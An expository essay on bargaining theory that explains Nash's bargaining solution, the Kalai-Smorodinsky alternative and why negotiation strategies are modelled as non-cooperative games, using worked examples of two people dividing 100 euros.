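# Why Negotiation Is Modelled as a Non-Cooperative Game

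## Bargaining problems and the two branches of game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A bargaining problem is one such situation, in which the parties could all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements, and none of them can impose one. For example, Ann and Bob can divide 100 euros if they agree on how to do it. If they do not agree, neither gets anything.

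To say anything exact about Ann and Bob, a theorist has to know what they want. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome to show how much a party values it. The simplest assumption is that utility equals euros, so a share of 60 is worth 60 to Ann and a share of 40 is worth 40 to Bob. Other functions are just as legitimate. If Ann needs 50 euros for a train home tonight, going from 49 to 50 may matter more to her than all the euros before it. If she is fond of Bob, her utility can also rise with his share. In his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash also assumed that each party fully knows the other's tastes. This is a strong assumption about real negotiators, but it does no harm in an example this small.

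An *offer* is a proposed agreement that the other party may accept or reject, such as "sixty for me, forty for you". The lowest offer a party would accept depends on what it gets if there is no agreement. The utility of that outcome is the party's *reservation value*, and the pair of reservation values is the *disagreement point*. For Ann and Bob it is (0, 0). It would be (0, 30) if Bob had a cousin who would give him 30 euros should the talks fail.

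An agreement is *individually rational* if it gives every party more than its reservation value. In whole euros there are 101 ways to divide the full sum, and 99 of them are individually rational. The other two give one person everything, which leaves the other no better off than with no deal. If Bob's reservation value were the cousin's 30 euros, he would need at least 31, and only 69 divisions would be individually rational.

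An agreement is *Pareto-optimal* when no other agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off. If Ann gets 60 and Bob gets 30, with 10 left unclaimed, the agreement is not Pareto-optimal, because 65 and 35 would be better for both. Every division of the full 100 is Pareto-optimal, even one that leaves Bob with nothing, so a Pareto-optimal agreement need not be fair. The criterion rules out more agreements when the parties value things differently. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts an early example of Nash's in which the goods include a bat, a ball and a knife. If the person who wanted the bat got the knife and the person who wanted the knife got the bat, a swap would make both better off.

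That still leaves Ann and Bob with 99 divisions that pass both tests, and each of them would like a different one.

### Protocols, strategies and equilibrium

How Ann and Bob get from 99 candidates to one depends partly on the *protocol*, the rules for who may say what, when, and what ends the negotiation. Under one protocol, Ann makes a single offer, Bob says yes or no, and the negotiation ends. Under another, each writes down a claim and seals it in an envelope. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each gets the amount claimed; otherwise neither gets anything.

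A *negotiation strategy* is a complete plan for what a party will do after every course the negotiation may have taken. With the single offer, Ann's strategy is a whole number from 0 to 100. Bob's strategy must contain an answer to each of the 101 offers Ann might make, so he has 2^101 strategies, or about 2.5 × 10^30. Nearly all of them make little sense, such as one that accepts 7, refuses 8 and accepts 9. A strategy that seems more sensible is to accept 30 or more and refuse anything less. The answers Bob never has to give also matter. If Ann offers 40 and Bob accepts, nobody sees how he would have answered an offer of 20, but his likely answer to 20 may be why Ann offered 40.

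The game with envelopes is easier to show in a table. To keep the table small, suppose each person may claim only 40 or 60. Each cell lists Ann's utility first, then Bob's.

| | Bob claims 40 | Bob claims 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann claims 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) calls this an equilibrium point. If Ann claims 60 and Bob claims 40, Ann would lose 20 by dropping to 40 and Bob would lose everything by rising to 60, so this is an equilibrium. So is the reverse, with Ann on 40 and Bob on 60. Two claims of 40 are not an equilibrium, because either person could gain 20 by switching to 60. Two claims of 60 are not one either, because either person could switch to 40 and get 40 instead of nothing.

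Nash also let players choose at random, and proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. Randomising adds a third equilibrium here, in which each person claims 40 with probability two thirds and 60 with probability one third. Against an opponent who does that, a claim of 40 always brings 40, and a claim of 60 brings 60 two times in three. Both claims average 40, so neither person can do better by changing. One time in nine both claim 60 and the money is lost, which shows that an equilibrium can be quite a bad result for everyone.

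### Where the line between the branches runs

*Cooperative game theory* is the branch that assumes parties can make enforceable joint agreements and studies which outcomes result, without modelling how the parties reach agreement. For Ann and Bob, a cooperative theorist writes down the pairs of utilities they could reach and the disagreement point (0, 0), then looks for a reason to pick one pair, for instance by setting general conditions that any acceptable answer should meet.

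*Non-cooperative game theory* models each party's separate choice of moves. A non-cooperative model must specify the protocol, the strategies it allows, and the utility each party gets from every combination of strategies. The table above is a small but complete example.

Cooperative and non-cooperative games are usually distinguished by whether binding agreements are available from outside the game. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, explained the distinction at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. In a cooperative game, he said, the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, so they can fully commit themselves to particular strategies, and in a non-cooperative game they cannot. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* similarly calls a game cooperative if the players may enter binding agreements before play, and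 non-cooperative if the theorist assumes no mechanism that would enforce them.

Textbooks commonly draw the distinction somewhat differently, saying that players in a cooperative game can coordinate and players in a non-cooperative game each decide alone. This version goes back to Nash, who wrote in 1951 that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". But in the same paper he described a cooperative game as one in which players may communicate *and* form coalitions that an umpire enforces. Two years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, he again assumed both that the two people can discuss the situation and agree on a joint plan, and that the plan is enforceable. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory and Strategic Interaction* also combines communication with a mechanism for binding agreements.

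As long as talk and enforcement arrive together, it makes no difference which of them a definition mentions. They can come apart, though.

Suppose Ann and Bob may talk before they seal their envelopes, but no court will enforce anything they say. They can agree to toss a coin, with Ann claiming 60 and Bob 40 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Neither gains by breaking this deal once the coin has landed, and each gets 50 on average. If they instead promise to claim 40 each, both have a reason to write 60. Talking makes this a cooperative game under the textbook wording, because Ann and Bob can now coordinate. The game is still non-cooperative under Harsanyi's wording, because each of them writes a claim alone and no one enforces their promises.

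Talk can also be useless. Suppose the rules change so that the whole 100 euros goes into Ann's account once both have signed a form, and Ann promises to pass on 50. If Bob signs, Ann ends up with 100 by breaking her word and 50 by keeping it. Bob can work that out, so he has no reason to sign, and more conversation will not help. With a contract that a court would enforce, they can have 50 each. Enforcement makes the difference here, which is a good reason to prefer Harsanyi's distinction to the textbook one.

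The two wordings also classify a commitment made without communication differently. Before meeting Bob, Ann might leave a notary an irrevocable instruction to refuse any share below 60. She would have coordinated with nobody, but she would have made the kind of irrevocable threat that Harsanyi's definition allows only in cooperative games. To keep the analysis non-cooperative, a theorist has to include the visit to the notary in the rules as one of Ann's moves.

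Nash did not mean his ban on communication to exclude negotiation from non-cooperative games, although read literally it would, because an offer is itself a communication. On the last page of his 1951 paper, he turns the steps of a negotiation into moves in a larger non-cooperative game. The parties may therefore talk as much as the protocol allows, and whatever they say counts as a move. A non-cooperative model must instead drop the assumption that a promise holds when nobody has a reason to keep it.

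When Bob accepts Ann's single offer in a non-cooperative model, the agreement is binding, but only because a yes ends the game with that division under the rules, just as a captured piece leaves the board in chess. Ann and Bob cannot bind themselves in any way the rules don't allow. In particular, they cannot commit in advance to which offers they will make or refuse. This is what "from outside the game" means in the dividing line between the two branches.

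### What the names do not mean

The word "non-cooperative" means that the model contains no outside enforcement, and it does not imply that the players are hostile. According to the background document for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, Thomas Schelling showed that many familiar social interactions fit non-cooperative games in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Ann and Bob, for example, both want to avoid two claims of 60 but disagree about everything else. A non-cooperative game can still end in agreement, as theirs does in both of the equilibria without randomising.

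It can even produce trust. Robert Aumann (2005), who shared that prize with Schelling, argued in his Nobel lecture that the theory of repeated games, where the same parties keep meeting, can account for altruism, loyalty, trust and revenge among players who only maximise their own utility. Suppose, in the example of the form and the bank account, that the 100 euros is on offer every month, and that Bob signs each time until Ann first keeps his 50, then never signs again. Let a euro next month be worth *d* euros to Ann today, with *d* between 0 and 1. If she always shares, she gets 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − *d*). If she keeps the money, she gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so a sufficiently patient Ann keeps her promise without a court to enforce it.

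The name "cooperative" misleads in the other direction, because players in a cooperative game need not be generous or care about the joint result. Even when she can sign an enforceable contract, Ann would rather have 99 euros than 50. Both branches assume that players are self-interested, in the technical sense that each pursues their own utility function, whatever it contains.

This separates both of them from *distributed optimisation*, where several agents each do part of the work but all share one goal. For example, a company's delivery vans might plan their routes together to burn as little fuel as possible. Suppose Ann and Bob wanted only to get as much money as possible out of the envelopes, no matter who held it afterwards. The four cells of the table would then be worth 80, 100, 100 and 0 to each of them. They would still have to avoid both claiming 60, which can be difficult if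 they cannot talk. But they would not disagree over who claims 60, and would have no reason to bluff or hide a reservation value. In a cooperative game the parties still have that disagreement, but they can make a settlement binding.

Researchers who study negotiation strategies now work mainly in non-cooperative game theory, although cooperative theory seems to suit negotiation better. Ann and Bob negotiate because an agreement would leave both of them better off, and if they reach one they may well sign a contract that a court would enforce. But the contract binds them only once they have agreed, and a negotiation strategy is a plan for what to do before that. In a RAND paper with the same title as the 1953 article, Nash (1950) described two ways to derive a solution, one from axioms and the other from a model of the negotiation process that is itself a non-cooperative game. According to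 Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, game theorists at first put most of their effort into cooperative solutions, and interest moved towards non-cooperative games, including non-cooperative models of bargaining, only in about the decade from 1970 to 1980.

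## What a cooperative model of bargaining says and what it leaves out

To derive a solution from axioms, Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* reduces a negotiation to the set *S* of utility pairs that the parties can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂). A *bargaining solution* is a rule *f* that picks one pair, *f*(*S*, *d*), from *S* for every such problem.

If Ann's and Bob's utilities equal the euros they receive, and they can split the money as finely as they like, *S* is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). Agreements that divide all 100 euros lie on its sloping side, and those that leave some money unclaimed lie below it.

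Nash assumed that *S* is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points also lies in *S*. He assumed this because the parties can agree to a lottery. Ann and Bob could toss a coin for the whole sum, which should count as the point halfway between (100, 0) and (0, 100). This requires the utility of a lottery to be the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Nash took utility functions of this kind from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

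Such a function describes a party's attitude to risk as well as its tastes. Suppose Bob is equally happy with 25 euros for certain and with a coin toss between 100 euros and nothing. Then his utility for 25 euros must be halfway between his utilities for 0 and 100 euros. The square root has this property, because √0 = 0, √25 = 5 and √100 = 10. Someone with these preferences is *risk-averse*. If Ann's utility equals her euros, she would want 50 euros for certain to give up the same toss.

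The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If *u* describes Bob's preferences, so does 3*u* + 7, or any *au* + *b* with positive *a*. Nash also had to assume that the set *S* is bounded and includes its edge, so that a highest value exists, and that some agreement would leave both parties better off than no agreement.

### The four axioms

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and asked which solutions meet them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, presents them as four axioms, which is now the usual form:

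- *Pareto optimality.* The solution is a Pareto-optimal point. In symbols, if *x* = *f*(*S*, *d*), then no other *y* in *S* has *y*₁ ≥ *x*₁ and *y*₂ ≥ *x*₂.
- *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. In symbols, if *d*₁ = *d*₂, and (*b*, *a*) is in *S* whenever (*a*, *b*) is, then *f*₁(*S*, *d*) = *f*₂(*S*, *d*).
- *Scale invariance.* A new zero or unit for a party's utility function changes the numbers in the solution but not the agreement behind them. In symbols, let *A* turn (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*a*₁*x*₁ + *b*₁, *a*₂*x*₂ + *b*₂), with *a*₁ and *a*₂ positive. Then *f*(*A*(*S*), *A*(*d*)) = *A*(*f*(*S*, *d*)).
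- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice. In symbols, if *T* ⊆ *S* and *f*(*S*, *d*) is in *T*, then *f*(*T*, *d*) = *f*(*S*, *d*).

Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions about the bargain in his 1950 paper, because he treated the freedom to rescale as part of the theory of utility. His efficiency condition was slightly weaker than the one above, since it excludes a point only if some other point is better for both parties. He justified symmetry as expressing equal bargaining skill.

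Nash defended the independence axiom by supposing that two rational people would agree on a certain bargain if all of *S* were open to them. They should also be willing to start by agreeing only that they won't try for anything outside a smaller set *T* that contains this bargain. *T* would then be their whole problem, so its solution should be the same bargain.

### The theorem and its proof

Nash proved that exactly one bargaining solution satisfies all four axioms. This *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their reservation values:

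(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂)

Only one available point has the highest product of gains. If two points tied for the highest product, the point halfway between them would have a higher one. For instance, gains of (40, 10) and (10, 40) each have a product of 400, but (25, 25) has a product of 625 and is available because the set of possible gains is convex.

The product rule satisfies the axioms. Raising one party's gain without lowering the other's raises the product, so the maximum is Pareto-optimal. In a symmetric problem, swapping the coordinates of the best point gives a feasible point with the same product. The best point is unique, so its coordinates must be equal. Rescaling a party's utility multiplies every product by the same constant, so the ranking of points doesn't change. The point with the highest product in a set also has the highest product in any subset that contains it.

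The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule satisfies the axioms. For any problem, scale invariance lets us choose new zeros and units so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1).

The next step uses convexity to show that, in the new units, no point of *S* can have coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose *S* contained (1.8, 0.4), whose coordinates sum to 2.2. Its product is only 0.72, but because *S* is convex, it would also contain the point one tenth of the way from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.4). That point is (1.08, 0.94), with a product of 1.015, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product in *S*. The same argument rules out any point (*a*, *b*) with a sum above 2, because a small step of size *t* from (1, 1) towards it changes the product by *t*(*a* + *b* − 2) plus a term in *t*², which is negligible when *t* is small.

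So all of *S* fits inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Nash used a square here, while *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) uses the triangle. The triangle is a symmetric problem, and its only Pareto-optimal point with equal coordinates is (1, 1), so by the first two axioms its solution is (1, 1). *S* is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the independence axiom it has the same solution. Undoing the change of units gives the point with the highest product in the original problem.

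Pareto optimality is nearly redundant among the axioms. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) describes Alvin Roth's 1977 result that Nash's theorem still holds if Pareto optimality is replaced with strong individual rationality, the requirement that each party get strictly more than its reservation value. Roth found in 1979 that if each party need only get at least that value, the axioms also allow one other rule, which always picks the disagreement point. An example shows why a rule that gives both parties a gain cannot waste money. Suppose a rule gave Ann and Bob 40 euros each out of 100, wasting 20. If only 80 euros were available, 40 each would still be possible, so the independence axiom would require the rule to give them 40 each. But the problem with 80 euros is the original problem in different units, so scale invariance would require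 it to give them 32 each, and no rule can satisfy both requirements.

Symmetry matters more because without it, Kıbrıs explains, the other axioms allow a family of rules, each of which maximises (*x*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)^(1−*p*) for some weight *p* between 0 and 1. This weight is usually called the first party's bargaining power. When utility equals euros, Ann gets 100*p* euros. Nothing in the model determines *p*, so a theorist who wants to know why Ann is the stronger bargainer has to look outside the model.

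### Two worked examples

Let Ann's utility be *x*, the number of euros she gets, and let Bob's be the square root of what he gets, √(100 − *x*). Both reservation values are 0. The Nash bargaining solution maximises *x*√(100 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

√(100 − *x*) = *x* / (2√(100 − *x*)), so 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, and *x* = 200/3.

Ann gets 66.67 euros and Bob gets 33.33. If Bob's utility were also equal to his euros, they would get 50 each, so his aversion to risk costs him 16.67 euros.

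The result follows from percentage changes in utility. At an even split, moving one euro from Bob to Ann raises her utility by 2% and lowers his by about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. At 66.67 and 33.33, the same move raises hers by 1.5% and lowers his by 1.5%, so the product can't rise any further. Kıbrıs applies the same mathematics to an imaginary negotiation over the tariff that a candidate country will charge on imports from the European Union. When the candidate becomes risk-averse, the agreed tariff falls from one half to one third. Kıbrıs credits Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler with the general rule that a party does better under Nash's solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

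Nash's example involves no money. Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four, and each object has a stated utility for each of them. The nine objects can be divided between them in 512 ways. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. Bill's larger gain does not mean he got the better deal, because his units of utility cannot be compared with Jack's.

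### The objection of Kalai and Smorodinsky

Most of the criticism has been about the independence axiom. Suppose again that utility equals euros for both Ann and Bob, so that Nash's solution is 50 each, and that a new law then bars Ann from taking more than 50. The even split is still available, so under the axiom it remains the solution. But Ann now gets the most she could get, while Bob gets half of the most he could get. He might well feel entitled to more.

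In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky sharpened the complaint with two problems. In both, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and neither party can get more than 1. The first set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). In the second, (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). The table gives the second party's highest possible utility for various utilities of the first.

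| First party's utility | Second party's best, first set | Second party's best, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.850 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.730 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.700 |

The second party's options are better in the second set at every level of the first party's utility above zero, where the two sets tie. Yet Nash's solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), since 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. The improvement in the second party's options therefore lowers its utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

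Kalai and Smorodinsky therefore replaced the independence axiom with one of *monotonicity*. Let *b*₁(*S*) be the highest utility the first party can get in *S*, and let *g*ₛ(*x*) be the highest the second can get while the first gets at least *x*. Monotonicity requires that if *b*₁(*S*) = *b*₁(*T*), and *g*ₛ(*x*) ≤ *g*ₜ(*x*) for every *x*, then *f*₂(*S*, *d*) ≤ *f*₂(*T*, *d*). The same must hold with the parties' roles exchanged. Together with the other three axioms, this again leaves exactly one solution. It is the last point in *S* on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point (*b*₁, *b*₂), where both parties would get their best outcome at once. Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

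The proof resembles Nash's, but it starts from a smaller set inside *S*. If units are chosen so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), the line meets the edge of *S* at some point (*k*, *k*). The set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (*k*, *k*) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so its solution is (*k*, *k*). *S* contains that set and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than *k* in *S*. No point of *S* gives either party more than *k* without giving the other less, so (*k*, *k*) is also the solution of *S*.

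In the pair of problems above, the new solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77), so both parties gain. When Bob's utility is the square root of his euros, Ann gets 61.80 and Bob 38.20. Under the law that caps Ann at 50 euros, she gets 33.33 and Bob 66.67.

The last example also gives an argument for Nash's solution. If the law is repealed, every old agreement remains available and new ones are added, yet the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts Bob's share from 66.67 to 50 because Ann's best possible outcome is now 100. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom allows this, since it protects a party only when the other's best possible outcome stays the same. One can also defend Nash's treatment of the original pair, because going from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises the first party's utility by 30% and lowers the second's by 9%, and those percentages do not depend on the units. The disagreement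 is about whether a party's best possible outcome, which the other would never accept, gives it a claim to anything, and neither theorem can settle that.

Kıbrıs describes an *egalitarian* rule, which gives both parties equal gains in utility. Nobody loses under this rule when the set of possible agreements grows, but it has to treat Ann's and Bob's units of utility as comparable. The *utilitarian* rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, has the same difficulty. The table below shows how many euros Ann gets under each rule when Bob's utility is the square root of his euros. In the last column, both utility functions are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which leaves everyone's preferences unchanged.

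| Rule | What it picks | Ann's euros, original units | Ann's euros, both scales 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | equal fractions of the largest possible gains | 61.80 | 61.80 |
| Egalitarian | equal gains | 9.51 | 61.80 |
| Utilitarian | largest sum | 99.75 | 75.00 |

### What drops out of the model

All four rules take the same input, a set of utility pairs and a disagreement point. Each rule therefore gives the same answer for any two negotiations with the same input, even if they differ in other ways. Economists call this property *welfarism*, and several have criticised it.

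de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, gives five negotiations that differ greatly in substance but have identical utility sets. In one of them, two people who are indifferent to risk can share up to 4 dollars. In another, an agreement can pay the first person up to 16 dollars but the second only up to 4, and the first person's utility is the square root of the dollars received. A third concerns four apples and four bananas. The first person's utility there is half the number of fruits received, and the second's is the square root of apples times bananas. Allowing for lotteries, each of these becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and Nash's solution is (2, 2). That means 2 dollars each in the first case, 4 dollars and 2 dollars in the second, and two apples and two bananas each in the third.

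These may all be sensible agreements, but de Clippel objects that the axioms no longer mean what their defenders take them to mean. Equal bargaining skill is a good reason to expect an equal split when two people are in the same position, as in the first negotiation. In the second, they are in the same position only after the theorist has translated dollars into utilities. De Clippel repairs this part of the theory by stating Nash's axioms in terms of actual outcomes and preferences, and by requiring that the solution not depend on preferences about unavailable outcomes. Nash's theorem then holds again.

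De Clippel's fuller description still leaves out the procedure, because it consists only of outcomes and preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob bargain in three different rooms. In the first, Ann makes a single offer, which Bob must accept or refuse. In the second, Bob makes the single offer, and in the third they talk until midnight. The possible agreements and the result of failing to agree are the same in all three rooms, so the Nash bargaining solution is 50 euros each every time. Most people would rather be Ann in the first room than in the second, but the model cannot represent why.

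The cooperative model leaves out negotiation strategies as well as the procedure. A bargaining solution is a function of *S* and *d*, neither of which contains an opening offer, a concession or a refusal. The model therefore can't be used to decide whether Ann should open at 80 or at 60, or to rank any plan above another. A researcher could still measure how far each agreement is from Nash's solution, but that evaluates the agreement, not the plan that led to it. For example, if Ann's strategy is to accept whatever Bob offers, she reaches the Nash bargaining solution if he offers 50 but gets only 5 if he offers 5.

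Cooperative models with three or more parties make a similar abstraction. Hart points out in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* that some parties may reach an agreement without the rest, so a single disagreement point is no longer enough. The standard replacement is the *characteristic function*, which Ray describes in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* as an account of the possibilities open to every coalition. In the simplest version, it assigns each coalition one number, the total its members can secure together.

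A theorist can use these numbers to work out the *core*, the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, counts it among the most central solution concepts in the cooperative branch. The core is not very informative for two parties because, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show, it contains every full division that gives each party at least its reservation value. For Ann and Bob, that means all 101 divisions in whole euros.

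With three parties, the core can be empty. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Bob, and any two of them can take the 100 euros by majority vote. For a division to be in the core, each pair must get at least 100 euros between them, or that pair would do better on its own. Adding up the three pairs counts everyone twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150 euros, but there are only 100. If Ann and Bob settle on 50 each, Carol can offer Bob 60 and keep 40. The outcome then depends on whether Bob can still back out, whether Ann gets a chance to reply, and who spoke first. An empty core means that some pair could do better under any division, but it leaves the actual result open because the characteristic function contains none of these details.

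### Where the cooperative approach serves well

A cooperative model needs little information, so it can answer some questions about a negotiation even when nobody knows its procedure, such as who spoke first or how long the talks lasted. Suppose utility equals euros for both Ann and Bob, and Bob's reservation value is the cousin's 30 euros. Nash's solution then maximises *x*(70 − *x*), so Ann gets 35 and Bob gets 65. The cousin's promise is worth 15 euros to Bob even though the cousin never pays.

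The approach also suits an arbitrator. Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining solution. It can describe what rational negotiators will agree on, which was Nash's reading, or recommend what they should agree on. If Ann and Bob hand their dispute to a judge, there are no offers and replies to model, so the analysis loses nothing by leaving out procedure. The independence axiom is also easier to defend for a judge than for negotiators. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, notes that anyone who chooses by maximising a single measure of social gain will satisfy it.

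A judge may still not like the axiom, and Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* replaces it with a principle of justice due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if it would be better for everybody, possibly after the parties swap places. In the case where Bob's utility is the square root of his euros, multiplying it by 9, which the theory permits, makes an even split worth about (50, 64) and Nash's solution about (67, 52). Swapping the numbers in the second pair gives (52, 67), and both are higher than in the even split. Mariotti proves that Nash's solution is the only one that never loses such a comparison, whatever units one chooses. The weakness is that the comparison favours Nash's solution over the even split only in the right units. In the original units, it favours neither.

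An arbitrator still has to learn the parties' utility functions. Nash assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, but the arbitrator may know neither party's. Bob gets 33.33 euros if he reports his true utility, the square root of his euros, but 50 if he claims that his utility equals his euros. Kıbrıs treats such reports as moves in a non-cooperative game. When both parties want as much as possible of a single good, each does best to appear as indifferent to risk as it can, whatever the other reports, and the arbitrator divides the good equally.

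## The argument for treating the negotiation as a non-cooperative game

Ann is preparing for her talks with Bob about the 100 euros, and she has two plans. In both she starts by asking for 70. If Bob refuses, the *firm* plan is to ask for 70 again, and the *yielding* plan is to come down to 50. The argument for comparing these plans in a non-cooperative model has four premises:

1. To call one negotiation strategy better than another, a model must contain strategies for each party and give an outcome for every pair of them.
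2. A cooperative model contains the possible outcomes of a negotiation but no negotiation strategies.
3. To contain strategies, a model must turn offers and replies into moves, and must state any deadline among its rules.
4. Once everything the parties can say to each other is a move, they have no other channel through which to settle jointly how they will move.

It follows that each party chooses its moves alone, which makes the game non-cooperative.

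The central model is Nash's model of the negotiation process, which he proposed in a 1950 RAND paper (published in 1953). Nash wanted to find what a cooperative game is worth to its players, not to rank ways of negotiating. People who write negotiating programs, the readers of de Jonge's textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), do need such a ranking. According to de Jonge, cooperative theory treats negotiation as a layer on top of a game. Someone who has to decide what a program will offer needs a model of that layer.

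### Comparing two plans

Suppose Ann and Bob alternate for a total of four turns, starting with Ann. On each turn, a party either accepts the other's latest proposal or makes a new one. If nobody has accepted by the end of the fourth turn, neither gets anything.

Under the firm plan, Ann accepts 70 or more and otherwise asks for 70. Under the yielding plan, she opens at 70, but on her second turn she accepts 50 or more and otherwise asks for 50. In both of his plans, Bob answers her opening by proposing 50 each. On the last turn he either gives in and accepts whatever Ann offers, or holds out and refuses anything below 50. Each cell lists Ann's utility and then Bob's, with utility equal to the euros received.

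| | Bob gives in | Bob holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is firm** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann yields** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Firmness gains Ann 20 euros if Bob gives in and costs her 50 if he holds out. So the better plan depends on what Bob does, which the table alone does not settle. Finding an equilibrium is one way to go further. Without the two columns for Bob's choices, Ann could not evaluate either of her plans.

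Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, describes the cooperative model as the last of several steps of abstraction. The most informative description of a strategic situation is the *extensive form*, a tree that specifies who moves when, what moves are available and what each player knows at each point. The *strategic form*, such as the table above, keeps the strategies but drops the timing. A cooperative model drops the strategies too, and keeps only the payoffs that each group of players can achieve. Serrano calls a coalition in such a model a "black box", and counts this as an advantage for some purposes, since a recommendation that ignores the procedure will not change with its unimportant details. But the details of the procedure matter to someone who is choosing between two ways of negotiating.

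The second premise needs one correction, because some cooperative models do contain strategies. Nash's 1951 definition of a cooperative game includes pure strategies and payoffs "as usual" and adds the assumption that the players can and will collaborate. But these are strategies for the underlying game, not for the negotiation.

Suppose Ann and Bob own competing ice-cream stalls, and each decides whether to advertise. If both advertise, each earns 40 euros. If neither does, each earns 50. If only one does, that one earns 70 and the other 20. Each earns more by advertising whatever the other does, so without a contract they both advertise and earn 40. A cooperative model lets them sign a contract not to advertise. It includes the strategies "advertise" and "don't advertise", but leaves out who drafts the contract and what happens if the other sends it back.

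To model the negotiation, the theorist adds its steps to the game. Suppose Ann proposes a contract under which neither advertises, and Bob signs or refuses. If he refuses, they play the advertising game and earn 40 each, so he gains 10 euros by signing. The contract talks and the advertising are now parts of one larger non-cooperative game. Nash wrote that this method turns the problem of analysing a cooperative game into that of finding "a suitable, and convincing, non-cooperative model for the negotiation".

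### Building the negotiation game

The two-by-two table gives the result of each pair of plans, but not the steps that lead to it. Those steps follow the protocol of *alternating offers*, in which two parties take turns to propose, and the other can accept a proposal or answer it with another. To write this protocol as a game, the modeller keeps track of the *history*, the list of all moves so far. A proposal can be a single number, Ann's share in whole euros. This is the course of the game when Ann is firm and Bob gives in:

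| History | Whose turn | Available moves |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | Ann | propose any share from 0 to 100 |
| 70 | Bob | accept, or propose |
| 70, 50 | Ann | accept, or propose |
| 70, 50, 70 | Bob | accept, or propose |
| 70, 50, 70, accept | nobody | none: Ann has 70 and Bob 30 |

In general terms, let *H* be the set of all histories that the rules permit and *Z* the set of those at which the negotiation is over. For every history *h* that is not in *Z*, the rules specify whose turn it is, *P*(*h*), and the moves open to that party, *A*(*h*). In this game, *Z* contains every history that ends in an acceptance and every history of four proposals. The utility functions *u*₁ for Ann and *u*₂ for Bob each assign a number to every history in *Z*. If the history ends with the acceptance of a proposal *x*, *u*₁ is *x* and *u*₂ is 100 − *x*. If it ends without an acceptance, both are 0.

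Ann's strategy *s*₁ is a function that assigns a move in *A*(*h*) to every history *h* at which it is her turn, and Bob's strategy *s*₂ does the same for his turns. Applying the two functions in turn from the empty history leads to exactly one finished history, *z*(*s*₁, *s*₂), which gives Ann the utility *u*₁(*z*(*s*₁, *s*₂)). Every pair of strategies therefore has an outcome, as comparing strategies requires. The two-by-two table shows the outcomes for only four of the many pairs. Ann moves at the start and after each of the 10,201 possible pairs of proposals, so the number of her strategies has more than 20,000 digits. The number of Bob's strategies has more than two million digits.

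A game's rules are separate from its utility functions. Economists call the strategy sets, together with the rule that turns strategies into outcomes, a *mechanism*, and Serrano points out that someone can design a mechanism without knowing what the participants want. Adding the participants' utility functions to the mechanism produces a game. A protocol is a mechanism, so the same protocol produces different games when the utility functions differ. For example, if Ann needs 50 euros for her train, the histories and the moves stay the same, but her yielding plan looks much safer.

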